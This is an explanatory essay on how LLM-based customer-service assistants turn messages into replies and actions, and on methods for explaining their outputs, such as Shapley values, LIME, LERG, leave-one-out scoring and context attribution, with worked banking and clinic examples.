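# Explaining what LLM-based dialogue systems say and do, and when an explanation is owed

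## How a dialogue system turns a message into a reply or an action

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Banks, airlines and public offices use them to answer questions and do small jobs that used to take a phone call. A growing number rely on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Wells Fargo, an American bank, counted 245.4 million interactions with its assistant in 2024, according to VentureBeat. The Singaporean bank DBS (2026) says its assistants reach more than 10 million customers.

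Sooner or later one of these customers asks why the assistant refused a request or why a card has stopped working. In an older program, somebody could look up the rule that applied. In a program with a language model, there may be no such rule, or the model's output may have determined which rule applied. People disagree about whether the bank then owes the customer an account of the rule, of both the rule and the model, or of neither. It is also unclear whether anyone could give a true account of the model. Both questions depend a good deal on how the system works.

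### From a message to a text

When a customer types "I lost my wallet, please cancel it" into her bank's app, the program starts from a string of characters. A clerk would see that she probably means the cards in the wallet, since nobody can cancel a wallet, and that it matters which cards she means and whether she wants them frozen for a day or cancelled for good.

A tokenizer, a small program that comes with the model, splits the string into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Common words are usually one token each, so her sentence comes to about eight. An unusual surname may take three or four. The model receives only each token's number in the list.

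Her message does not go to the model alone. The surrounding software joins it to other text, and everything the model processes before its next output is the context. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, lists the usual contents: a system prompt with standing instructions, information about the current circumstances such as the conversation so far, and the task itself. For assistants that can trigger actions, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) writes the context after k turns as a sequence:

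s_k = ⟨sys, (x₁, y₁, o₁), …, (x_k, y_k, o_k)⟩

Here sys holds the instructions and the descriptions of the available tools, x is a message from the user, y is the model's response, and o is what the tools returned, such as a list of the customer's cards. The user sees the x's and most of the y's but normally not sys or the o's, so the words that decided an answer may be ones she never saw.

The model then turns the whole context into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. In the Transformer, the architecture behind most current LLMs, the characteristic operation is self-attention, in which the model computes how much weight each token should give to the other tokens and replaces the token's vector with the weighted sum. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q,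 K and V (queries, keys and values) come from multiplying the input by three learned tables of numbers, d is the length of a query vector, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. Through self-attention, the "it" at the end of her sentence can carry information from "wallet" and from a list of cards much earlier in the context.

After the last layer the model returns a score z for every entry in the token list, and a second softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

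P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The operator controls the temperature, T. Suppose the instructions ask for a one-word command and the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.55 for "cancel", 0.30 for "freeze" and 0.15 for "ask". A random draw then yields "freeze" in about three runs out of ten. At T = 0.5 the probabilities move further apart, to roughly 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, and as T approaches zero the software in effect picks "cancel" every time. In American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the consultant Steven Ramirez complains that an AI bot gives five different answers to the same question put five times. His complaint is fair when the system draws at random and the probability is spread over many answers, but much less so when the operator has turned the temperature down.

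The software appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model again to get the next one, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it: P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and so on, where x is the initial context. An early token thus affects the probability of everything after it. For example, once "cancel" is in the context, a polite sentence about freezing becomes very unlikely.

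### Three jobs and three designs

A language model only produces text, as Weber stresses, and any effect in the world, such as cancelling a card, depends on what the surrounding software does with that text. A dialogue system can use the model for any of three jobs. The model can interpret the message by turning it into something the program can act on, such as a command or a filled-in field. It can word the reply. It can also choose the action, meaning anything the system does beyond producing text. Designers give the model different combinations of these jobs, and the following three cover most cases.

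| Design | Interpreting | Choosing the action | Wording the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules throughout | Written patterns or a small trained classifier | Rules in code | Prepared texts |
| Model interprets, rules act | LLM | Rules in code | Prepared texts, sometimes reworded by an LLM |
| Model chooses the action | LLM | LLM, through tool calls | LLM |

A rule in code is a rule that software executes, so that the same recorded facts always lead to the same action. The older industrial design relies almost entirely on such rules. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) gives an insider's description of this design, since it comes from Rasa, a company that sells software for building assistants. A classifier assigns each message to one "intent" from a fixed list and picks out the details, so "I need a taxi to the station" becomes the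 intent of booking a taxi plus a destination. A program of written rules then prompts the user for any missing details. The fixed list is a weakness because a developer may create one intent for blocking a card and another for replacing it, but some messages fit several tasks. Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes that she has lost her wallet.

Bank of America's assistant Erica is the closest large example of a system that uses rules throughout, though it uses machine learning to match messages to intents. American Banker reports that Erica has more than 700 intents, each a curated answer or workflow, and that the bank deliberately kept large language models out of it. Bank of America (2025) likewise describes a library of more than 700 responses. When a customer asks to send Jorge $20 for lunch, Erica fills in a payment form for the customer to confirm. This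 description may be out of date, since Fortune (2026) reports that the bank built an updated version of Erica's architecture in 2025 to suit newer models.

In the middle row of the table, an LLM replaces the classifier but the rules stay. Wells Fargo's assistant works this way, according to the bank's chief information officer, Chintan Mehta. The bank's own systems transcribe the customer's speech and remove personal data, a Google model returns the intent and the relevant details (for example, that the request concerns a savings account), and the bank's software does the rest. VentureBeat quotes Mehta as saying that none of the bank's programming interfaces pass through the model. American Banker, however, states that American banks do not yet offer customers assistants based on large language models. The two reports are consistent only if an assistant counts as LLM-based when the model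 writes the answers but not when it only interprets requests, and much of the dispute over explanations starts from that definition.

Bocklisch and colleagues built a system called CALM that divides the work in the same way. The model translates the conversation into short commands, and a program of written rules carries them out. When a user types only "card", the model can output a command to clarify, and the code then asks whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel it. For "I lost my wallet, please cancel it", the model might output the same command or the one that starts a cancellation. In the second case, the code would run the cancellation procedure exactly as written. An optional component uses a model to reword the prepared replies, and its makers warn that the new wording may not keep the exact meaning. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar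 approach at Alibaba, in which an expert's procedure is written as source code and a deterministic engine runs it. The engine calls the model for bounded sub-tasks but never to choose the path through the procedure.

In the last design, the model's output also selects the action, through a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) formalizes this. The model samples a set of calls C given the user's request u and the tool descriptions D, just as it samples any other text, C ~ π(· | u, D). The software executes the calls and returns the results, O = Exec(C). The model then produces either further calls or a reply, so neither the sequence nor the number of steps is fixed beforehand. For the lost wallet, the first call might fetch the list of cards. If the result shows a debit card and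 a credit card, the next output might freeze both, cancel one, or ask the customer which she means.

The bank may well have a policy, for instance that the assistant must freeze a lost card first and cancel it only after the customer confirms. If the policy is in the system prompt, the model may or may not follow it. *Agent WARPP* (2025), which deals with customer service and other fields that need strict procedures, notes that models with many tools to choose from sometimes misuse them or invent calls. Bocklisch and colleagues similarly object that the developer of such an assistant does not control the task's logic. An operator can put code between the call and its execution. According to The Business Times' *‘Fight AI with AI’*, Singapore's financial regulator proposed in July 2026 that firms verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. Such a check can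 stop a bad action, but it doesn't prevent the model from proposing one.

DBS plans to let its retail assistant block or replace cards in a chat from the fourth quarter of 2026, but only for logged-in customers. The Straits Times' *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* gives November as the earliest date. The bank calls this "agentic". Weber compared 22 systems and found that vendors' move to the word "agent" tends to coincide with models that plan several steps and show the user only the outcome. The DBS assistant is therefore probably a case of the last design, though the announcement leaves open whether the model or coded rules will pick the action.

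### What "black box" means

Many language models that people call black boxes can be inspected, because their developers have published the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Anyone with enough hardware can load them, stop the calculation at any layer and print every value that led to "cancel". The printout doesn't include a readable reason, because an enormous number of values each contribute a little and no weight is labelled "a lost card is a stolen card". With a small decision tree, a reader can follow the branches to the result without further help. Atakishiyev and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models like this and use "explainability" for the secondary methods needed when a model is too complex to follow directly, though they concede that many writers treat the two words as synonyms.

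Opacity of this kind comes from complexity, and publishing more files does not remove it. Opacity can also come from secrecy. A model's provider may withhold the weights, and a bank may withhold its system prompt or its fraud rules. Disclosure does remove this second kind, at least for readers able to use what they get. Either kind can occur without the other. A three-line rule in a bank's code can be obscure to a customer because nobody will show it to her. A model with public weights and a public prompt remains obscure even to its own developers. Many assistants combine both kinds. Wells Fargo sends its requests to a Google model, and a bank in that position often cannot inspect the weights, even if it has engineers who could analyze them.

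Another, more mundane obstacle is missing records. If nobody stored the context, nobody can reconstruct the model's input afterwards, and even a perfect method of explanation needs that input.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation can concern one output or the whole system. "Why did the assistant cancel my card on Tuesday?" is about one output, and researchers call the answer a local explanation. "How does the assistant handle reports of lost cards?" is about the system. Answering the general question may not answer the specific one, because the bank can describe its procedure correctly without knowing why a particular message triggered it.

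The cause of an output is also different from its justification. A causal account describes what produced the output: the customer wrote "cancel", the model turned that into a cancellation command, and the code executed it. A justification gives the reasons the result was acceptable: she was logged in, she had reported a loss, and the bank's terms allow cancellation on request. A system may reach a defensible result because of an irrelevant feature of the text, or an indefensible one through steps that are fully traceable. People often confuse causes with justifications, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) connects this to the human habit of justifying our actions afterwards with plausible stories.

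Most real questions are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when the speaker leaves the alternative unstated. The assistant may have cancelled the card rather than freezing it because the user used the word "cancel". It may have cancelled the credit card rather than the debit card because the debit card had already expired. It may have acted rather than asking first because no rule in code required confirmation. These explanations answer three different questions about the same event, and answering one does not answer the others. A contrast also makes an explanation easier to give, because the explainer needs to find only the difference that mattered.

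The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations causes the most trouble with language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Suppose the customer asks why her card is gone and the assistant replies that lost cards carry a high risk of fraud. She will probably accept that. Now suppose an engineer reruns the conversation with "I am tired of my wallet, please cancel it" and gets the same command. It seems the word "cancel" was enough and the loss made no difference. The explanation was plausible but unfaithful, even though the cancellation may have been justified. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case, because whether an explanation is faithful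 can have legal consequences. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the way developers train language models pushes the models' accounts of themselves towards plausibility.

The engineer's rerun is a modest test of faithfulness, which nobody can observe directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers must rely on stand-in tests, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models. A test is worth little unless the explanation could have failed it, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. The paper cites an earlier finding that some methods produce the same explanations even after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers, so those explanations cannot describe the model. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, it also treats faithfulness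 as a matter of degree. It describes the opposite failure as well: a text that perfectly preserves the information inside the model, but in a private code that no human can read, would be accurate but useless to a customer.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

A user who types "why?" may mean any of several things, and the place to look for the answer changes with the meaning:

- Why this reply? She may want to know where a statement came from, say the claim that a new card takes five days. The source might be a document in the context, a prepared text, or nothing firmer than the model's training.
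- Why are you asking me this? When the assistant wants the last four digits of a card, the answer in a rule-based flow is usually short. The next step needs them.
- Why won't you do it? A refusal can come from a rule in code, from an instruction in the prompt, from the model's own training, or from a separate filter that checks messages for safety. From the outside all four may look the same.
- Why did you do that? This concerns the action, and it is the question with money attached. It also splits in two, because the customer may be asking how the system understood her or why the bank does such a thing when it has understood correctly.

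Other people want explanations for other reasons. Atakishiyev and colleagues count regulatory, scientific, industrial, developmental and social reasons, and conclude that the value of an explanation depends on its audience. A developer whose assistant has cancelled a card that the customer wanted frozen needs to find the step that went wrong, and to know whether rewording the prompt would fix it or break something else. She can use technical detail that would be useless to the customer. An auditor is more interested in thousands of customers than in one, and needs to know whether those who write in broken English get their cards cancelled more often than others, and whether the written policy matches what the system does. A court examines a single case, often long afterwards, and needs to know what the customer wrote, what else the context contained, which software carried out the cancellation,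 and who at the bank had decided that it could do so without asking the customer.

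## Why a generated reply is harder to explain than a classical prediction

### A score that staff can check by hand

A classical prediction comes from a model that takes a fixed set of inputs and returns one number or one of a few fixed classes. Some of these models are simple enough to need no special method of explanation. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, describe an imaginary urgent-care clinic that must decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The staff add up a score:

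s = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (elevated troponin) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

Each term in brackets counts as 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if it isn't. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A patient who scores 2 or more goes on the fast track.

A nurse enters the data for a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG. The troponin result is not back yet, so she enters 0 for it, and the score is 1.5. When the result comes back elevated, she changes the 0 to a 1 and the score rises to 2.5. A doctor asks why the patient is now on the fast track, and the nurse answers that the ECG was abnormal and the troponin elevated. The doctor can check that these two facts add up to 2, which is enough without the patient's age. The doctor can also work out that a normal ECG, a normal troponin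 result or a clear non-cardiac cause would each have lowered the score to 1.5. Four yes-or-no facts have only 16 combinations, so the clinic could print every possible decision on a card.

Anyone who reads the formula can see its two flaws. It treats a missing troponin result the same as a normal one, and it counts age at half the weight of an ECG without justification.

The clinic then adds an assistant built on a large language model. Staff paste in the same facts, and the assistant recommends the fast track, citing the patient's age and ECG. The doctor asks what would reverse the recommendation, and it replies that a normal troponin result and a less worrying ECG might. When she asks about troponin alone, it says that depends on the overall picture, but it would still lean towards the fast track. When the nurse adds the elevated result, the recommendation and the reasons both change, and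 the staff have no fixed list of factors to check the change against. A human specialist might well have given the doctor the same answers, but nothing ensures that the assistant's next recommendation will be consistent with the answer it has just given.

Pafla and colleagues argue from this that a system is explainable when it gives users stable things to act on, so that they can change a fact and know what will follow. On this view, which they call embodied explainability, explainability is not a property hidden inside a model. They build on Paul Dourish, who studies how people use computers, and on enactivism, the view in cognitive science that understanding comes from acting in the world. In another of their invented cases, a waiting-room screen calls tickets 7 and 9 and then jumps to 31, 27 and 44. An AI assistant displays its reasons, such as "higher risk", but the patients keep arguing.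 Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies and that number 10 will follow them. The patients sit down again, although she hasn't explained how the software ranked anyone.

With a camera in the room and access to emergency bulletins, the assistant might have made the same announcement. Pafla and colleagues accept that more context can help, but only if it lets the system take part in what people are doing there. They are criticizing open-ended chat, and they reject the conclusion that linear models are good and language models bad. They expect that a system with visible, editable intermediate steps could meet their standard. A banking assistant that displays the card it is about to cancel and waits for the customer to confirm already does some of this.

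A more serious problem is that people can often predict what a system will do without knowing why it does it. The clerk's announcement would have calmed the room even if it had been false and the software had favoured the manager's friends. A court that wants to know why a bank cancelled a card last year needs the cause, which a good set of controls doesn't provide. The thesis is a better account of what people need to use a system than of explanation in general. The clinic example also makes classical models look easier to explain than most are, since few have only four inputs.

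### Dividing the credit among the words

The clinic's staff could still probe the assistant by pasting in the facts again with one of them changed. Attribution methods do something similar in a systematic way. They score each part of an input by how much it influenced the output, and researchers first developed many of them for classifiers. One of the best known uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the formula:

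φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ X∖{i}} [ |S|! (|X| − |S| − 1)! / |X|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

X is the set of words in the message, S is any group of them without word i, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the words in S. The last bracket is how much the output changes when word i joins S. The fraction in front weights the groups so that the result is the average of this change over every possible order of adding the words.

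Suppose a bank's classifier receives the message "cancel card" and returns the probability that the customer wants to cancel a card. The probability is 0.90 with both words, 0.30 with "cancel" alone, 0.20 with "card" alone and 0.10 with neither. "Cancel" adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. "Card" adds 0.10 or 0.60, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the probabilities for the full message and the empty one.

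Deleting one word at a time gives a different result. Without "cancel" the probability falls by 0.70, and without "card" it falls by 0.60. These add up to 1.30, more than the total to be divided, because both deletions remove what the words contribute jointly. The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It also gives equal scores to words that contribute equally, and zero to a word that never changes the probability. However, computing it exactly requires running the model on every possible group of the words. Two words need four runs, but 20 words need 2²⁰, or about a million, so in practice people estimate the value from a sample of groups.

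LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead fits a simple model to the complicated one. It makes variants of the message by deleting words at random, records the classifier's output for each, and looks for the word scores whose plain sum comes closest to those outputs. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, write this as

Φ = argmin E[(P(y | x̃) − Φᵀz)²]

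where x̃ is a variant and z is a row of ones and zeros that records which words it keeps. Variants close to the original count for more. For "cancel card", a fit with a constant term and equal weight on all four versions gives 0.45 and 0.35 again. It predicts a probability of 0.775 for the full message, however, when the classifier returned 0.90. A plain sum cannot express that two words do more together than apart.

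### From a list of scores to a table

The "cancel card" example had a single number to explain. A reply has one probability for each of its tokens, so a message with M parts and a reply of N tokens produce a table of M × N scores. The message "I lost my wallet, please cancel it" has eight tokens, so a reply of 20 tokens would produce 160 scores. A context of 2,000 tokens and a reply of 100 would produce 200,000, too many for a customer to read.

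There is a way to shrink the table. The logarithm of the whole reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains this sum, which again gives one score per input token. But the sum combines parts of the response that a customer may want explained separately. If the assistant confirms a cancellation and adds that a new card takes five days, the first statement may depend on the customer's word "cancel" and the second on a document in the context. *TokenShapley* (2025) keeps the table for such cases and scores every context token separately for each response token.

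The number of possible outputs also grows. Bank of America's Erica matches a message to one of roughly 700 intents, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token sequences. Almost all of these are gibberish with a probability close to zero, so the figure overstates the practical difficulty, but even two plausible tokens at each position would allow about a million plausible replies. This matters because most why-questions are contrastive. An engineer can list a classifier's other classes and ask why the runner-up scored lower, but nobody can list all the alternatives to a paragraph of text.

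### LERG, an early method for dialogue

Tuan and colleagues designed LERG (local explanation of response generation) for dialogue models in 2021. It produces the full table, in these steps:

1. Take a message from a collection of conversations, together with the reply that a human gave to it.
2. Delete parts of the message at random to make variants.
3. For each token of the human reply, have the model compute the token's probability given the full message and given each variant. The earlier tokens of the reply stay in place throughout.
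4. Compare the probabilities. One version of LERG fits scores to their ratio, much as LIME does. The other follows Shapley and averages the change in log-probability when a part of the message goes back in.
5. Enter the results in the table, with a row for each part of the message and a column for each token of the reply.

In the Shapley-style version, the score of message part i for reply token j, averaged over m variants that lack part i, is

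Φ_ij = (1/m) Σ [ log P(y_j | x̃ ∪ {x_i}, y₁, …, y_{j−1}) − log P(y_j | x̃, y₁, …, y_{j−1}) ]

The logarithm makes the columns comparable. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the probability of one reply token from 0.90 to 0.60 and that of another from 0.04 to 0.01. The first effect is ten times larger if we subtract the probabilities. But the second token's probability fell by a factor of 4 and the first's by a factor of only 1.5, so the second effect is larger if we subtract their logarithms (1.39 against 0.41).

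Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on two dialogue models they had trained further on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They removed the top-scoring words and measured how much less probable the human reply became, to see whether those words were necessary. They then kept only those words to see whether they were sufficient. Both tests used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when a text is more probable. The Shapley-style version beat an unweighted Shapley value by 12.8% on necessity and 5.1% on sufficiency. The LIME-style version beat LIME by only 2.2% and 3.4%.

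They also showed crowd workers the top fifth of the words in a message and asked them to pick the right response from four candidates. The workers were right 56.03% of the time with words chosen by the Shapley-style version of LERG, 53.65% with the unweighted Shapley value, and 36.15% with randomly chosen words. The relative gain over Shapley is the lower end of the 4.4 to 12.8% improvement that Tuan and colleagues claim overall. The 2.4-point difference between the two methods is weak evidence, because each method received 600 answers and, if those were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points. The task also measures whether people can guess a human's reply from a few words, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

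LERG's main limit lies in its first step. Its scores concern the probability that the model gives to a human's reply, which the model may never have produced. Tuan and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a sampled reply is only one of many possible draws and errors build up along it. The choice makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned about conversation, but a customer wants to know about the message on her screen. One could apply the same formula to the sampled reply, but the published tests don't show how well that would work. Tuan and colleagues also warn readers not to rely fully on such scores. In one of their examples, LERG linked "carry" to bags and suitcases where the phrase was about carry-on luggage, and they could not rule out either the model or the method as the source of the error.

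### Many replies would have been acceptable

Tuan and colleagues point out that "How are you today?" has many good answers, and that "Good. Thank you for asking." does not match the question word for word. The same is true when a customer reports a lost wallet. An assistant could apologize and ask which card she means, freeze everything and tell her so, or give her a phone number, and it could word each of these replies in many ways.

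A person who asks for an explanation of a generated reply has to say which feature of it she wants explained. She may want to know why the assistant asked a question instead of acting, but not care why it wrote "sorry to hear that" rather than "oh no". Token probabilities don't separate these two kinds of choice, so a method that explains the exact wording may mostly explain differences that matter to nobody.

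Researchers can turn the reply into one number so that the Shapley value has a single quantity to divide. Naudot and colleagues run the model on different parts of a prompt and measure how similar each output is to the output for the full prompt, using vectors that represent the meaning of texts. The resulting scores depend on the similarity measure. "I have cancelled your card" and "I have not cancelled your card" share almost all their words, so a general measure may place them close together even though they mean opposite things to the customer. An engineer can choose a better measure, such as whether the reply confirms a cancellation, but she then has to decide what the explanation is about before running it.

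### Each token depends on the ones before it

Each token a model generates joins the context, so the model's output becomes part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict that an adjective will follow, but a reader who asks where "noir" comes from is looking for the word "black". The same attribution method gives either answer, depending on whether the analyst has it score the model's own words.

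Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions, using a small open model and answers of at most 16 tokens. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the attribution, the user's question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that carry no content. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. The split may be quite different for longer replies or with other methods.

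Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading the first kind of score as if it were the second. For example, an assistant may include a false statement in its summary of a document. If the scores show that the words just before the false one mattered most, a developer may conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error. She would then adjust how the model generates text, when the cause could be a misleading sentence in the document. Some methods do not address this problem. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages the scores for the input over all generation steps and discards those for generated tokens.

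The dependence of later words on earlier ones also makes some true explanations useless. If the model happens to generate "frozen" early in a reply, it will very probably go on to explain how to unfreeze the card. It would be correct to explain the later sentence by saying that the word "frozen" was already there, but that wouldn't give the customer any of the information she wanted.

### Earlier turns carry over

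The clinic score for one patient doesn't depend on what the nurse entered for the previous patient, or on the order in which she filled in the fields. In a conversation, the context for the fifth reply normally includes the first four, and when the nurse types "Cancel it", she may be referring to something she wrote ten minutes earlier.

An error in one reply can persist because the reply becomes part of the input for later ones. Suppose a customer has a debit card and a credit card, and the assistant's first reply mentions "your credit card" although she meant the debit card. If she overlooks the mistake and later types "yes, cancel it", an attribution method may correctly trace the cancellation to the words "your credit card" in the context. But the model generated those words too, so they need their own explanation. She also cannot test the system by typing her last message into a new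 conversation, because the input would lack the earlier messages.

The table also grows as the conversation continues. If each turn adds 20 tokens from the customer and 60 from the assistant, ten turns add up to 800 tokens, and another 60-token reply gives a table of 48,000 scores. Treating each turn as one unit takes less computation, with 2¹⁰ or 1,024 groups for an exact Shapley value, but it can only identify which turn mattered, not which word in it. Naudot and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their analysis to single calls of the model.

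### The same input can give a different reply

When the temperature is above zero, random draws account for different replies to the same message. At temperature zero there is no draw, but the replies can still differ. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

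The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the software divides up its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch even though a user has no control over which batch her request lands in. The reply a bank customer receives could therefore depend on how many other people were writing at that moment.

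These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared single requests with batches of 32 on a small model. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. But one changed token alters the context for everything after it. At a rate of 0.19%, and if the changes were independent, a 400-token answer would have a slightly better than even chance of containing one. When they had a model solve school mathematics problems, 53.8% of its answers differed between the two conditions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the largest variation in tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If an assistant gives "cancel" a probability of 0.55 and "freeze" 0.30, both tokens are in that range.

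Operators can remove this kind of variation if they accept slower processing. With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts came out identical, but in a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a widely used program for running models, reports up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and exactly one in deterministic mode. Tests can miss the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had no effect on one model when the input was 512 tokens long, but that the effect returned at 384 tokens with smaller batches. An operator who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which opposes the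 push for determinism, OpenAI warns its business users that identical requests may give slightly different outputs.

Variation between runs can make attribution scores add up to the wrong total. In the "cancel card" example, the output for "cancel" alone is added in the score for "cancel" and subtracted in the score for "card". If the model is run again for the second score and returns 0.40 instead of 0.30, the score for "card" drops to 0.30 and the total is 0.75 instead of 0.80. Naudot and colleagues prove that a correct total isn't guaranteed when each output is drawn afresh, and they restore the guarantee by storing the first result for each group of words and reusing it. The scores then add up correctly, but a stored result may be unrepresentative. Averaging many runs is better but takes more computation. An engineer with access to the model's probabilities can use them directly, which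 removes the random draw and leaves only rounding differences.

Random sampling also limits how fully a reply can be explained. If "cancel" had a probability of 0.55 and "freeze" 0.30, and the model drew "freeze", then no word in the message explains why the assistant froze the card instead of cancelling it, because both words were likely and chance decided between them.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

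Language models look hard to explain next to the clinic score partly because the score is so simple. Many systems that sort messages by intent use neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for their choices off the weights either. The attribution methods used to explain them are also disputed. Nguyen cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a class of methods, including the Shapley-based ones, can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, such as detecting that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. Generation can also be seen as classification. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes every step as a choice among the tokens in the vocabulary, so any method made for classifiers applies to it. On this view, a reply is a few hundred classifications in a row, and the difference between the old systems and the new ones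 is one of size.

The objection is right about opacity. A neural classifier with millions of weights and a language model with billions are both too complex for anyone to follow, and a bank that can't explain its intent classifier gains nothing by pointing out that the classifier isn't an LLM. Pafla and colleagues' criterion also groups the two together. The clinic's staff can work with the score because its terms are their own categories, and neither kind of network has such terms. Rounding can change a classifier's choice too, but only when two classes are almost tied, and the error doesn't spread because the classifier chooses once and doesn't use that choice as input.

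The objection is weaker on the question of what an explanation should be about. The developers of an intent classifier write the list of intents, so they decide in advance which outcomes are possible and which count as different. With a free reply, someone has to decide afterwards which outcomes to distinguish, and two careful people may do it differently. Once they agree on a question, such as why the assistant refused, they can estimate the probability of a refusal and treat it much like the probability of a class. Developers who restrict a language model to a handful of commands have also decided the possible outcomes in advance, so their system's interpretation step is much closer to a classifier than to open-ended chat, even though the model may be the same.

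## Tracing replies and actions to parts of the conversation

An engineer who wants to know why an assistant made a particular statement can usually score sentences or larger parts of the context instead of every token. A context of 2,000 tokens may consist of about a hundred sentences, or of a few larger parts such as the system prompt, two help pages and the customer's messages. Scoring only these parts, and only for that statement, gives her a list short enough to read. Most methods of this kind assume that a part mattered if the statement would have been less probable without it.

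### Leaving out one passage at a time

Suppose a customer asks how long a new card takes, and the assistant answers "Five working days." Besides her question, the context contains a help page, the card's terms and conditions, and a list of fees. The engineer removes parts of the context and has the model compute how probable the same answer is without them. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

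| Removed | Only the help page gives the delivery time | The terms give it too |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Help page | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Terms and conditions | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| List of fees | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Help page and terms | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The simplest method, leave-one-out, scores each part by how much the log-probability of the answer falls when only that part is removed. When only the help page gives the delivery time, removing that page lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.10, so the page scores log 0.80 − log 0.10 = 2.08. The terms score 0.01 and the list of fees scores 0, so the method correctly picks out the help page.

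Then the bank adds the delivery time to the terms. The help page now scores 0.02 and the terms 0.01, because the model can still get the delivery time from one when the other is removed. An engineer who trusted these scores would conclude that the model had answered from its training, although the answer becomes improbable when both pages are removed. This problem is probably common in customer service, where terms repeat help pages and the assistant's earlier replies repeat both. The Shapley value would divide the credit almost equally between the two pages (1.06 and 1.05), but computing it requires more runs.

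### Removing parts at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many parts at once and work out afterwards which of them mattered. Their method has these steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a variant of the context by tossing a coin for each source and dropping it on tails. Make 32 variants or more.
3. For each variant v, have the model compute f(v), the probability of the original statement given the user's question and whatever came before the statement in the reply.
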